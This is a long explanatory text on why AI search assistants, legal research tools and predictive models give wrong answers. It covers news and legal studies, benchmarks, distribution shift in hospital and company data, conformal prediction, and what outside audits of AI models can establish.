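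A search can't find a page that its index leaves out. City AM's *ChatGPT sidelines BBC as AI news skews sources* describes a study in which a British think tank asked four AI tools about current affairs. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, while Google's AI Overviews cited it in 52.5% of answers. Some publishers license their articles to AI companies and others try to block them, which probably explains part of the difference. Leaving out a publisher matters less for facts that any large newspaper could supply, such as the new pope's name, than for a local court ruling that may be on only one site.

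A page can also be in the index and lose out in the ranking. Many systems represent the question and each page by an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the meaning of a text, and score the page by the angle between the two lists:

similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's embedding and d is the page's. Suppose the question is (4, 1), an old profile headed "Who is Pope Francis?" is (4, 2), and a news report headed "Cardinals choose Robert Prevost" is (2, 3). The profile scores 0.98 and the news report 0.74, so the outdated page ranks first. The formula doesn't include the page's date. A search engine can add it, but old pages still get through. When the BBC asked Copilot about bird flu, it used a 2006 article as its source and wrote that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

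Similar wording can mislead a search in other ways. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research assistant, for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. The assistant offered a real case decided by another judge, probably because its text often mentions a judge and the plaintiff was named William Luther.

A model may answer from its training data even when the right page is in its input. Copilot wrote that the current pope was Francis and then that he had died on 21 April 2025. It had presumably found the second fact in its search, but its training text contained twelve years of statements that Francis was pope. In May 2025, Gemini treated Donald Trump's re-election as a future possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information.

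Finally, the citation may not support the claim. ChatGPT stated correctly that Francis became pope in March 2013, but cited the Wikipedia article about Yle, the Finnish broadcaster that had asked the question.

Outsiders can rarely tell which step failed. Gemini's answer about the Pope cited nothing, so it may have come from memory without any search.

### The FACTS tests

Google's FACTS suite tests some of these abilities separately. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe its four parts and give results for 15 models as of December 2025. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score, 68.8, which is the average of its four results:

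| Part | Task | When an answer counts as accurate | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Answer a hard question with a web search tool | It matches the known answer | 83.8% |
| Parametric | Answer a factual question from memory | It matches the known answer | 76.4% |
| Grounding | Write a long answer using only a supplied document | The document supports every claim that needs support, and the answer meets the request | 69.0% |
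| Multimodal | Answer a question about an image | It covers the essential facts on a human-written list and contradicts nothing | 46.1% |

The Search questions usually need several lookups. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, whom the model must first identify. All models use the same search engine, so the scores reflect how well each model uses it.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 7.4 points higher with search than from memory, but that gap doesn't measure what search adds, because the two tests use different questions. For the memory test, the researchers kept only questions that had answers in Wikipedia and that five open-weight models had all failed. For the search test, they removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. From some groups of questions, they also removed those that an earlier Gemini model could answer with search. Hacks/Hackers'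 *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* also claims in its headline that the benchmark shows search tools help, but these scores cannot establish that.

Measuring the effect of search requires giving a model the same questions with and without it. Cheng and colleagues came close to this while preparing one group of two-step questions. Gemini models of the time answered 30% correctly without search and 38% with it, though newer models may gain much more.

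Using a given document appears to be a separate skill from memory and search. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on Grounding, about five points above its successor, but it scored 13 points lower on memory and 20 points lower on search.

Other models judge the answers, and on the Grounding test they make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared the two judges with human ratings of 320 answers. The percentages they published imply these counts:

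| Judge | Unsupported answers it caught (of 68) | Supported answers it wrongly failed (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |

The two judges had F1 scores of 46 and 50 out of 100 at detecting unsupported answers. F1 combines the share of unsupported answers that a judge catches with the share of the answers it flags that are in fact unsupported. The human raters passed 79% of the answers, while the two judges passed 70% on average, so the published Grounding scores may be several points too low. A difference of a few points between two models could also come from the judges.

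The Multimodal judges did better, with average F1 scores of 72 for assessing whether an answer covers the essential facts and 78 for assessing whether it avoids contradictions. Cheng and colleagues give no such figures for Search and Parametric, where judging is easier because it involves comparing a short answer with a known one.

As in the tests of memory, the ranking by accuracy does not distinguish refusals from wrong answers. On Search, Claude 4.5 Opus answered 73.2% of the questions correctly and declined 16.9%, so it was wrong on about 10%, compared with about 12% for Gemini 3 Pro.

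According to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest, GPT-5.2 led Grounding in March 2026 with 76.17%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Search with 85.56% and Parametric with 78.93%. OpenAI and Google have both released newer models since.

Google designed the tests and competes in them, which Hacks/Hackers considers a reason for caution about the rankings. As a safeguard, Kaggle, a Google subsidiary, runs the evaluations and keeps about half of the questions private (Google DeepMind, *FACTS Benchmark Suite*, 2025).

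### Legal research tools

Products add their own search engines, document collections and instructions, so a model's test score is a poor guide to how well a particular product works. Magesh and colleagues tested three legal research tools in spring 2024, when the tools' vendors were advertising RAG as a solution to hallucination. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not choose questions based on the results. The questions covered general legal research, rules that vary by place or time, and simple facts about cases, and some contained false premises.

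The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. A refusal or a correct answer without a source counted as incomplete. Only a correct answer with a valid source counted as accurate. A second rater checked 48 of the answers and agreed with the first verdict on 85.4% of them.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
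|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | about 18% |
| **Contributing causes, as shares of the hallucinated answers** | | | |
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |

(One answer can have several causes.)

Lexis, Westlaw and Practical Law all hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without any documents. Practical Law's hallucination rate was about the same as that of Lexis, but it left most questions without a complete answer, and nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis, so each Westlaw answer had more chances to include a mistake.

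The causes of the errors also differ. Lexis often went wrong in the search, while Westlaw more often found useful documents but misread them. In one error that a better search engine would not have prevented, Westlaw wrote that the Supreme Court had treated collateral as a return of loan money in *Robers v. United States*, when the court had held the opposite.

The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, so these rates don't measure how often the tools err in everyday use. The products have also changed. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites the 17–33% range from the version published in 2025, but those figures describe tools from two years earlier. Outside testing isn't easy to repeat, because Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, refused the team access to its main tool three times and granted it only after they released their first results.

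### News assistants

For the EBU and BBC study, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding a slant that the source lacks). On each criterion, they rated an answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues.

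They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. This figure includes answers that were true but badly sourced, so it is not an error rate, though it is often quoted as one. Significant sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, and significant accuracy problems affected 20%. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had a significant problem with the quotations.

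Gemini raised the overall rate, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, compared with an average of about 34% for the other three assistants. All four had significant accuracy issues in between 18% and 22% of their answers. The test may explain part of Gemini's sourcing problem, because the prompts asked assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and Gemini often responded with phrases such as "according to Radio France" without linking to a Radio France page.

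The broadcasters have a stake in the results because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, and their own staff rated the answers. But they published many examples in enough detail for others to check, and the mistake about the Pope is a matter of fact rather than editorial judgment.

The BBC had run a similar test six months before. In the BBC's samples, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%, even though the first round had used paid versions of three of the four products. The samples were small (362 answers, then 237), and the methods differed slightly. In January 2026, a Polish readership research organisation presented a Polish-language repeat of the study. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) describes its results as similar. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU's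 members want to continue the research on a rolling basis.

### Invented citations in court

Such errors have consequences in court, where judges and opposing lawyers look up the cases a party cites. Damien Charlotin's online database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions about material that AI invented, usually citations. An early entry is *Mata v. Avianca* from June 2023, in which a New York lawyer cited cases that ChatGPT had fabricated.

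The database contained about 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). On 4 June 2026 it contained 1,545, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). By 10 October 2026 the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal software vendor.

These numbers show that invented citations keep reaching courts, but they don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. Charlotin warns, in the note quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, that he tracks court decisions, not every fake citation or use of AI. The list therefore omits filings that nobody checked or that the judge ignored. The increase could come from wider use of AI, more careful judges or better reporting of cases to Charlotin.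 The list also mixes research tools with chatbots that answered from memory, so it provides little evidence about RAG.

### What each remedy catches

Developers and users have four main ways to reduce these errors. The table compares them on the errors from the Pope example:

| Remedy | Right page missed | Outdated page chosen | Memory overrides the page | Citation does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
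| A citation for each claim | No | If the reader checks the date | If the reader opens the source | If the reader opens the source |
| Automatic check that the source supports the claim | No | No | Often | Often |
| Structured database | For facts it contains | If someone keeps it current | No | No |
| Human check | Only with a new search | Usually | Yes | Yes |

A citation beside each claim shows readers where to check it, unlike a list of links under the whole answer. Perplexity once listed 19 links under an answer about an earthquake in Myanmar and referred to only three of them. Claim-level citations also make unsourced claims obvious. But they don't prevent errors by themselves, and they can make a bad answer more convincing. Yle's reviewers called many of the citations they checked "ceremonial" because the citations looked thorough but did not support the claims.

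Vendors can also promise less than buyers think. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which Magesh and colleagues consider true only in that the links lead to real documents. A tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would meet that standard. Software that only confirms that a cited case exists would catch the fabrications in *Mata v. Avianca*, but it would miss the error in Westlaw's account of *Robers*, which is a real case.

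An automatic support check goes further by having a second model read the source and judge whether it supports the claim, which is the test of evidential grounding. This check should catch ChatGPT's citation of the article about Yle, as well as a model writing "Francis" from a page about Leo. It cannot catch an outdated source, because a profile from 2013 fully supports the statement that Francis is pope.

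The FACTS judges' results give a rough idea of how reliable such a check would be. If an assistant had withheld every answer that GPT-5 judged unsupported in the 320-answer trial, the share of unsupported answers among those shown would have fallen from 21% to 11%. The assistant would have withheld 46 unsupported answers, but also 69 supported ones. The judges had to find a single unsupported claim anywhere in a long answer, so checking one claim against one passage may be more reliable.

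Structured databases deal with the errors that a support check misses. A table of office-holders could list Leo XIV as pope, with a term starting on 8 May 2025. The assistant would look up the current holder instead of choosing between old and new articles. This works for facts that fit into fields, such as benefit rates and company directors. It doesn't help with a question like "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", which the broadcasters also asked.

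AI tools that draw on legal databases can still rely on overruled law. These databases have long marked cases that later courts overruled, and Westlaw's tool could draw on those marks. Magesh and colleagues still found it repeating rules from overruled cases without citing them. They suspect that the system writes the text first and then suppresses citations to flagged cases, which would remove the warning and leave the error. Lexis's tool made a subtler mistake when they asked it about abortion law. It cited a case that was still valid, but relied on that case's description of an older one, which the Supreme Court had since overruled. The database had correctly marked the cited case as good law, but the mark applied to the whole case, not to the sentence the tool had used.

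People can catch every error in the table, but few check. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports a 2026 Reuters Institute survey in which 4% of respondents said they always or often click from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. The 4% understates how often chatbot users check, because it includes many respondents who don't use chatbots for news. Among ChatGPT users, one in four say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

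Lawyers have stronger reasons to check. UNC Law Library notes that Florida's court rules now require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. But Magesh and colleagues point out that a lawyer who verifies every proposition by hand loses much of the time the tool was supposed to save. Reading all the cited cases also won't turn up a later ruling that the search missed, so the lawyer has to do her own search to find it.

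## Performance on records from hospitals, companies and sensors

Hospitals, companies and public agencies keep much of their information as blood test results, sales tables and temperature readings. A model that does well on its developer's tests can do badly on such records. One common reason is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it is given in use.

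### What can change

Let X be what a model receives, such as a patient's message, and Y what it should predict, such as how urgent the case is. The training and test cases follow one probability distribution, P(X, Y), and the cases in use follow another, Q(X, Y). Distribution shift means that P and Q differ. Each of them is a product of two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs, and P(Y | X) is how likely each outcome is for a given input.

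Sometimes only the inputs change. A triage tool tested mostly on young adults might move to a clinic for the elderly, where a message that was rare in testing is common but indicates the same level of danger. In other cases, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. During an epidemic, "cough and fever" may indicate far more danger than it did a year earlier.

Missing data can also mean different things at different hospitals. One hospital may order a certain blood test for every feverish patient, while another orders it only for those who look very ill. A missing result at the first hospital probably means that somebody lost the sample, but at the second it suggests that the patient looked fairly well.

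Finally, people can behave differently. Patients with the same illness may describe it in different words, leave out a symptom or ignore the advice they get.

### A high average and a failing group

Overall accuracy is an average over groups of cases, weighted by the size of each group:

accuracy = Σ (share of cases in group g) × (accuracy in group g)

A small group of cases has little effect on overall accuracy. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) tested models on 300 patient messages, of which only 26 needed emergency care. Suppose a clinic uses a model that sorts the other 274 correctly and recognises 20 of the 26 emergencies, for an overall accuracy of 98% (294/300). The clinic then opens the service to people writing in a second language. In 300 new messages with the same mix, the model still sorts the 274 non-emergencies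 correctly but recognises only 6 of the 26 emergencies. Overall accuracy is still 93% (280/300), but accuracy on emergencies has fallen from 77% to 23%.

Even a perfect score on 26 emergencies is weak evidence, because a model that misses one emergency in ten would still catch them all about 6% of the time. The leading models in the study made no severe triage errors of this kind, which the paper calls encouraging but no guarantee of safety.

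### Hospital records in 2024

In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) tested models on the records of 2,400 real emergency patients with abdominal pain. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). Privacy rules prevented the researchers from sending the records to OpenAI or Google, so they used Llama 2 and models derived from it.

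On a sample of 80 patients, the models were 16 to 25 percentage points less accurate than four hospital doctors, even with all the relevant information supplied. They did worse when they had to request the examinations, blood tests and scans themselves. Across the full set of patients, Llama 2 Chat's accuracy fell from 58.8% to 45.5%. Both tests used the same patients, so the drop came from having to gather the information.

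The models also misread simple numbers. The researchers gave three of them laboratory results with the normal range and asked whether each result was low, normal or high. Llama 2 Chat recognised 26.5% of the low results, and the best model recognised 70.2%. Small changes in wording also affected accuracy. Asking for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" lowered one model's accuracy on gallbladder cases by 10.6 points.

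These models are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases*, for example, reports high diagnostic accuracy for OpenAI's o1 and for DeepSeek-R1, although its data came from a single institution. But the distinction between interpreting a complete record and finding out what belongs in it remains important in later studies.

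### Good answers that did not reach the user

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in Britain up to two of ten written medical scenarios each. Participants had to name the possible conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any method they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

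The models did well at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the whole scenario, but less well in conversation with participants:

| Model | Named a relevant condition from the full scenario | Named one in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The participants did worse again. Whichever of the three models they used, fewer than 34.5% of their final answers included a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

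A lack of medical knowledge cannot explain these losses, because the same models had named the conditions from the full text. Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important details, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

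The models also gave inconsistent advice in response to similar messages. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, describes two participants who reported symptoms of a bleed on the brain. One wrote of the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly sent them to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible", and the model recommended lying down in a dark room.

The interaction between participants and models explains less of the failure to choose the right course of action. Given the full scenario, the models on their own were right only 56.3% of the time on average. Participants using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. Better conversations could have closed the gap between participants and models, but many answers would still have been wrong.

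The usual tests would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with simulated patients played by a language model, but this did not solve the problem, because the simulated patients did better than the real people and their results were only weakly related to those of the real people.

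The participants were imagining symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe them differently. The three models also date from 2024, so the study does not show how people would fare with 2026 models.

### Newer medical evidence

Current models have more medical knowledge but still often fail to request the information they need. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) rebuilt patient conversations step by step and asked 11 models what the patient should do next. When the right action was to get more information first, the models chose it in only 33.5% of cases, even with a prompt that explained the task, and they often recommended care too early. Doctors depend heavily on asking patients for information. In a classic study cited by *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the diagnosis reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final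 one in 66 of 80 cases.

The same paper describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, by Ramaswamy and colleagues. For more than half of the patients with emergencies, the product's advice was to see someone within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care, when friends or relatives played the symptoms down. In a separate test on breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* rated GPT-5.5 the best of three models, but all three underestimated some serious cases.

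*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students, in which those who used a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. They may have gained so much more than Bean's participants because medical students know which findings matter and can judge a suggestion.

Google has tested a chatbot that takes patients' medical histories. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one under the study's safety rules, although they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company paid for the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. Even if one conversation in 50 had a problem serious enough to stop it, there would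 be a 14% chance of seeing none in 98 conversations.

None of these studies repeats Bean's comparison with untrained people and current models. Bean's team plans further studies in other countries and languages, and over time.

### Did a model of planetary orbits learn gravity?

Models can also fail on new tasks when the records are complete and nobody has to hold a conversation. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets, whose behaviour follows a known law. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had found that orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for much else:

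F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a model with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.)

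To find out whether the model had learned more than the shapes of orbits, they developed what they call an inductive bias probe. It tests how a model generalises from a few examples of a new task:

1. The researchers choose a theory and list the facts that matter in it. For Newton these are masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They make up many small tasks whose answers depend only on those facts.
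3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each task.
4. They check whether the copies give similar answers for cases that are similar according to the theory, and different answers for cases that differ.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same test on a simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The orbit model did poorly. Its copies often gave similar answers for very different planetary states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

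The researchers then trained the model to predict the force itself and used software to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems yielded five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. The simple program's predictions gave Newton's law every time.

A light planet's orbit around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so its positions cannot reveal the force on it. This is a fair objection, and Vafa and colleagues anticipated part of it. When they searched for a force law, they gave the model two true force values from each test system, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it failed too.

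In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame how the model received its numbers. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were no more related than any other two, and the model never fully learned their order. Liu's team used continuous numbers instead and added noise to the training data, which stopped small errors from building up.

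They then varied how many past positions the model could see. With 100 positions, its activations contained the measurements of the ellipse almost exactly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less precisely (about 0.9). With two, the activations contained the force almost exactly (about 0.999). The model that saw 100 positions, whose approach resembled Kepler's, made better long-range predictions. Vafa's result therefore does not show that such networks cannot represent Newton's force. But Liu's team also used a simpler set of orbits, and being able to read the force from the activations does not prove that the model would use it in a new task.

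A small model of orbits is also very different from a commercial language model trained on physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues did test o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on five solar systems. For each system, they gave the models the coordinates and ten of the 450 force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, but this may only be because the models did not recognise the problem.

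Pretraining can still help a model that has not learned the underlying rules. In the same paper, a model trained on moves from the board game Othello often reconstructed boards that were wrong but allowed the same legal next moves as the real ones. After further training, it correctly identified which player had more pieces 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same network without pretraining. Companies and hospitals should therefore test a model on the task they plan to use it for, because a model that predicts the next entry in a record well may still do that task poorly.

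### Company tables

On ordinary tables, the main baseline is gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), Noah Hollmann and colleagues outperformed it with TabPFN, a model trained on millions of artificial tables. TabPFN reads the labelled rows of a new table and predicts the missing labels without further training. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest older methods did after four hours of tuning.

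The test rows came from the same tables as the labelled rows, which makes the task easier than forecasting next year's sales. *TabReD* (2024), by Ivan Rubachev and colleagues, tested methods on eight industrial datasets, using later records than those the methods were trained on. The methods ranked differently than they did when the rows were split at random. Boosted trees and fairly simple neural networks did best, while more elaborate networks brought no clear benefit. This comparison predates the 2025 version of TabPFN, so it doesn't show how well that model predicts later records.

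Real company databases are also much larger and messier than a single table. *Spider 2.0* (2024), by Fangyu Lei and colleagues, collects database tasks from real businesses, some involving more than 1,000 columns. An agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview solved about a fifth of them, but over 90% of the tasks in an older, tidier benchmark. Newer models may do much better, but the gap shows that a high score on tidy tables can be a poor guide to performance on messy ones.

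### Sensors and maps

Forecasts of electricity demand can be compared with an even simpler baseline, the seasonal naive method, which predicts that next Tuesday will be like last Tuesday. *Chronos* (2024), by Abdul Fatir Ansari and colleagues, describes a foundation model trained on many kinds of time series. On datasets it had not seen, the model beat this baseline overall and was about as good as models trained specifically on those datasets.

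Training on text appears to be much less useful for forecasting. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024), Mingtian Tan and colleagues took three forecasting systems built around language models and either removed the language model or replaced it with one simple layer. The forecasts were no worse, and in most cases they improved.

Foundation models for satellite images also have mixed results. *PANGAEA* (2024), by Valerio Marsocci and colleagues, found that these models did not consistently beat ordinary networks trained from scratch on the task.

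*Trust in foundation models and GenAI* (McKenzie, Janowicz and Kessler, 2025) attributes part of the difficulty to the measurements themselves. Researchers might take soil samples at scattered points and use a formula to estimate the nitrogen content of every square in a five-metre grid. The estimates become less accurate further from a sample, but a model trained on the grid usually treats them all as equally reliable. Air quality sensors can be more common in wealthy districts, and wildlife observations cluster near roads. A test that uses only places with sensors can therefore miss large errors elsewhere, just as the triage tool's overall accuracy hid its failure on emergencies.

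### Testing locally and adapting the model

The most direct precaution is to test a model on the records of the place that will use it. *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes* points out that hospitals use different templates and abbreviations, so good results at one may not carry over to another. Its sample of 52 cases was too small to judge performance on some parts of the body. If 26 in every 300 messages are emergencies, a clinic would need about 3,000 messages to get 260 emergencies, unless it deliberately searched for them.

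The test should also include the people and software around the model. A model's high medical exam scores were not enough for Bean's participants to do well. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical employee who tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." One program adds the employee's messages about deadlines, another wrongly classifies the case as a crisis, and the language model responds to that classification. A test of the language model alone would miss this error.

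If the local results are poor, the hospital can adapt the model by training it on local examples or by changing its input. Specialised training does not always help. The two medical models that Hager and colleagues tested were no better overall than the general ones. In *PSEBench* (2026), which tests how models sort reports of patient safety incidents, three medical models ranked lowest of the 15 tested. Simpler changes can be more useful, and Hager and colleagues overcame some of their models' problems by giving them only the abnormal laboratory results.

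### Monitoring after deployment

A good result on a local test can go out of date, so the hospital has to keep checking. It can quickly spot a change in the inputs, such as more messages from elderly patients or more missing blood tests. To detect that the same symptoms now have a different cause, it also needs separate figures for small groups and information about what happened to the patients, which may take weeks to get.

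The model may also change without notice. *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models* tested three chatbots in July 2026 and recorded the name each one displayed. The names stayed the same, but the vendors do not disclose whether the models behind them do. A hospital can check for such changes by regularly giving the system the same test cases and comparing the answers.

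### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee of how often the set contains the truth. The hospital sets aside n cases whose correct labels it knows, and gives each a score for how badly the model did. A simple score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. To be right with a probability of at least 1 − α, the hospital then finds the cut-off

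q = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new patient, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than q.

With 99 cases and α = 0.10, q is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.85. For a new message, the model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.70, "emergency" 0.20 and "routine" 0.10, so their scores are 0.30, 0.80 and 0.90. The set contains "urgent" and "emergency", and a nurse can decide between them.

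The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the 99 old cases and the new one would be equally likely in any order. The score of the new patient's correct label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set includes the correct label. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, although the sets will then be large.

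Distribution shift breaks the assumption because the new case is no longer interchangeable with the old ones. If patients start writing in a way that confuses the model, the correct labels will tend to have higher scores. If 40% of them now score above 0.85, the sets will contain the correct label only 60% of the time, while the software still reports 90%.

The guarantee is also an average over all patients. If emergencies make up 26 of every 300 cases, the sets could contain the right label for 94% of the other patients and only 48% of the emergencies, and still reach 90% overall. The hospital can prevent this by calculating a separate cut-off for each label. For 90% coverage it needs at least nine known cases per label, and many more for a stable result.

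Some versions of the method allow for shift. If only the inputs have changed, the hospital can give more weight to old cases that resemble the new patients, as Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). This requires knowing how much more or less common each kind of input has become, and it fails if the same symptoms now have different causes. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès instead adjusted the cut-off after every outcome, making the sets larger after a miss and smaller after a success. This keeps the long-run error rate near its target however the data change, but the hospital must learn the true outcomes, and the sets grow only after some patients have already received a wrong answer.

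## Outside audits

A hospital can test a model on its own records, but those tests can't show whether the developer's safety claims are true, because most of the evidence for them is inside the company. In an audit, someone examines a model or developer against stated criteria and reports the result. The auditor needs criteria that define a pass, evidence good enough to apply them, and independence from the company, and the report needs to reach people who can use it.

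A benchmark produces a score, but nobody has to decide whether the score is good enough for a given use. A developer's own test can have strict criteria and excellent evidence, but the testers work for the company, which can leave out findings it dislikes. The Transparency Index has criteria, outside scorers and a public report, but its scorers took the companies' statements as true. The invented references in Deloitte's review show that someone has to check auditors' work too.

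### What each kind of access can establish

Stephen Casper and colleagues, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), compared what auditors can learn with different kinds of access. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a welfare office's model treats letters from people with foreign names as less urgent:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
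| Black-box | Send in letters and read the labels | Changing only the name changes the label |
| White-box | Also examine and alter the weights and internal computations | Which internal states carry the effect, and whether later training removed it or only hid it |
| Documents and staff | Read training records, internal tests and policies, and interview employees | Whether the developer knew, and what it did about it |

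An auditor with black-box access has to guess which inputs might cause a failure. If she has the weights, she can search far more efficiently by calculating which small change to an input would push the output towards failure. She can also retrain the model slightly on a few examples. If this brings back a dangerous ability that the model's refusals normally block, the developer had suppressed the ability without removing it.

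Auditors need both a model's weights and the company's documents. An auditor who has only the weights can't tell whether the company uses the same version in its product, or whether it ignored a warning from its own staff. The company's records contain only the failures it looked for, so auditors need the weights to look for others.

Developers worry that white-box access would leak their most valuable property. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can work on the company's premises, or through an interface that runs the auditors' methods and returns the results without releasing the weights. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and helped write the paper, says white-box methods give greater confidence in claims about safety. Apollo has an interest in such access, but that does not affect whether the technical argument is sound.

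Even full access to the model doesn't cover the software around it. Neumann and Singh give the example of a content moderation service, which looks like a single component from outside. An auditor inside the company would find a model, filters, a queue for human review and settings for individual customers. An audit of the model alone can't show which of these parts let a harmful message through.

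### How much a clean test proves

Suppose an auditor runs 30,000 tests and the model fails none of them. If the model fails with probability p each time, and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 30,000, the bound is about 1 in 10,000. If people use the model ten million times a day, a failure rate that high would mean about 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the auditor would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

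Even the bound of 1 in 10,000 assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. An auditor who writes 300 scenarios and uses software to produce 100 variants of each has 30,000 tests, but a model that handles one variant will probably handle the others. In the worst case, the 30,000 tests are only as informative as 300 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 1 in 100.

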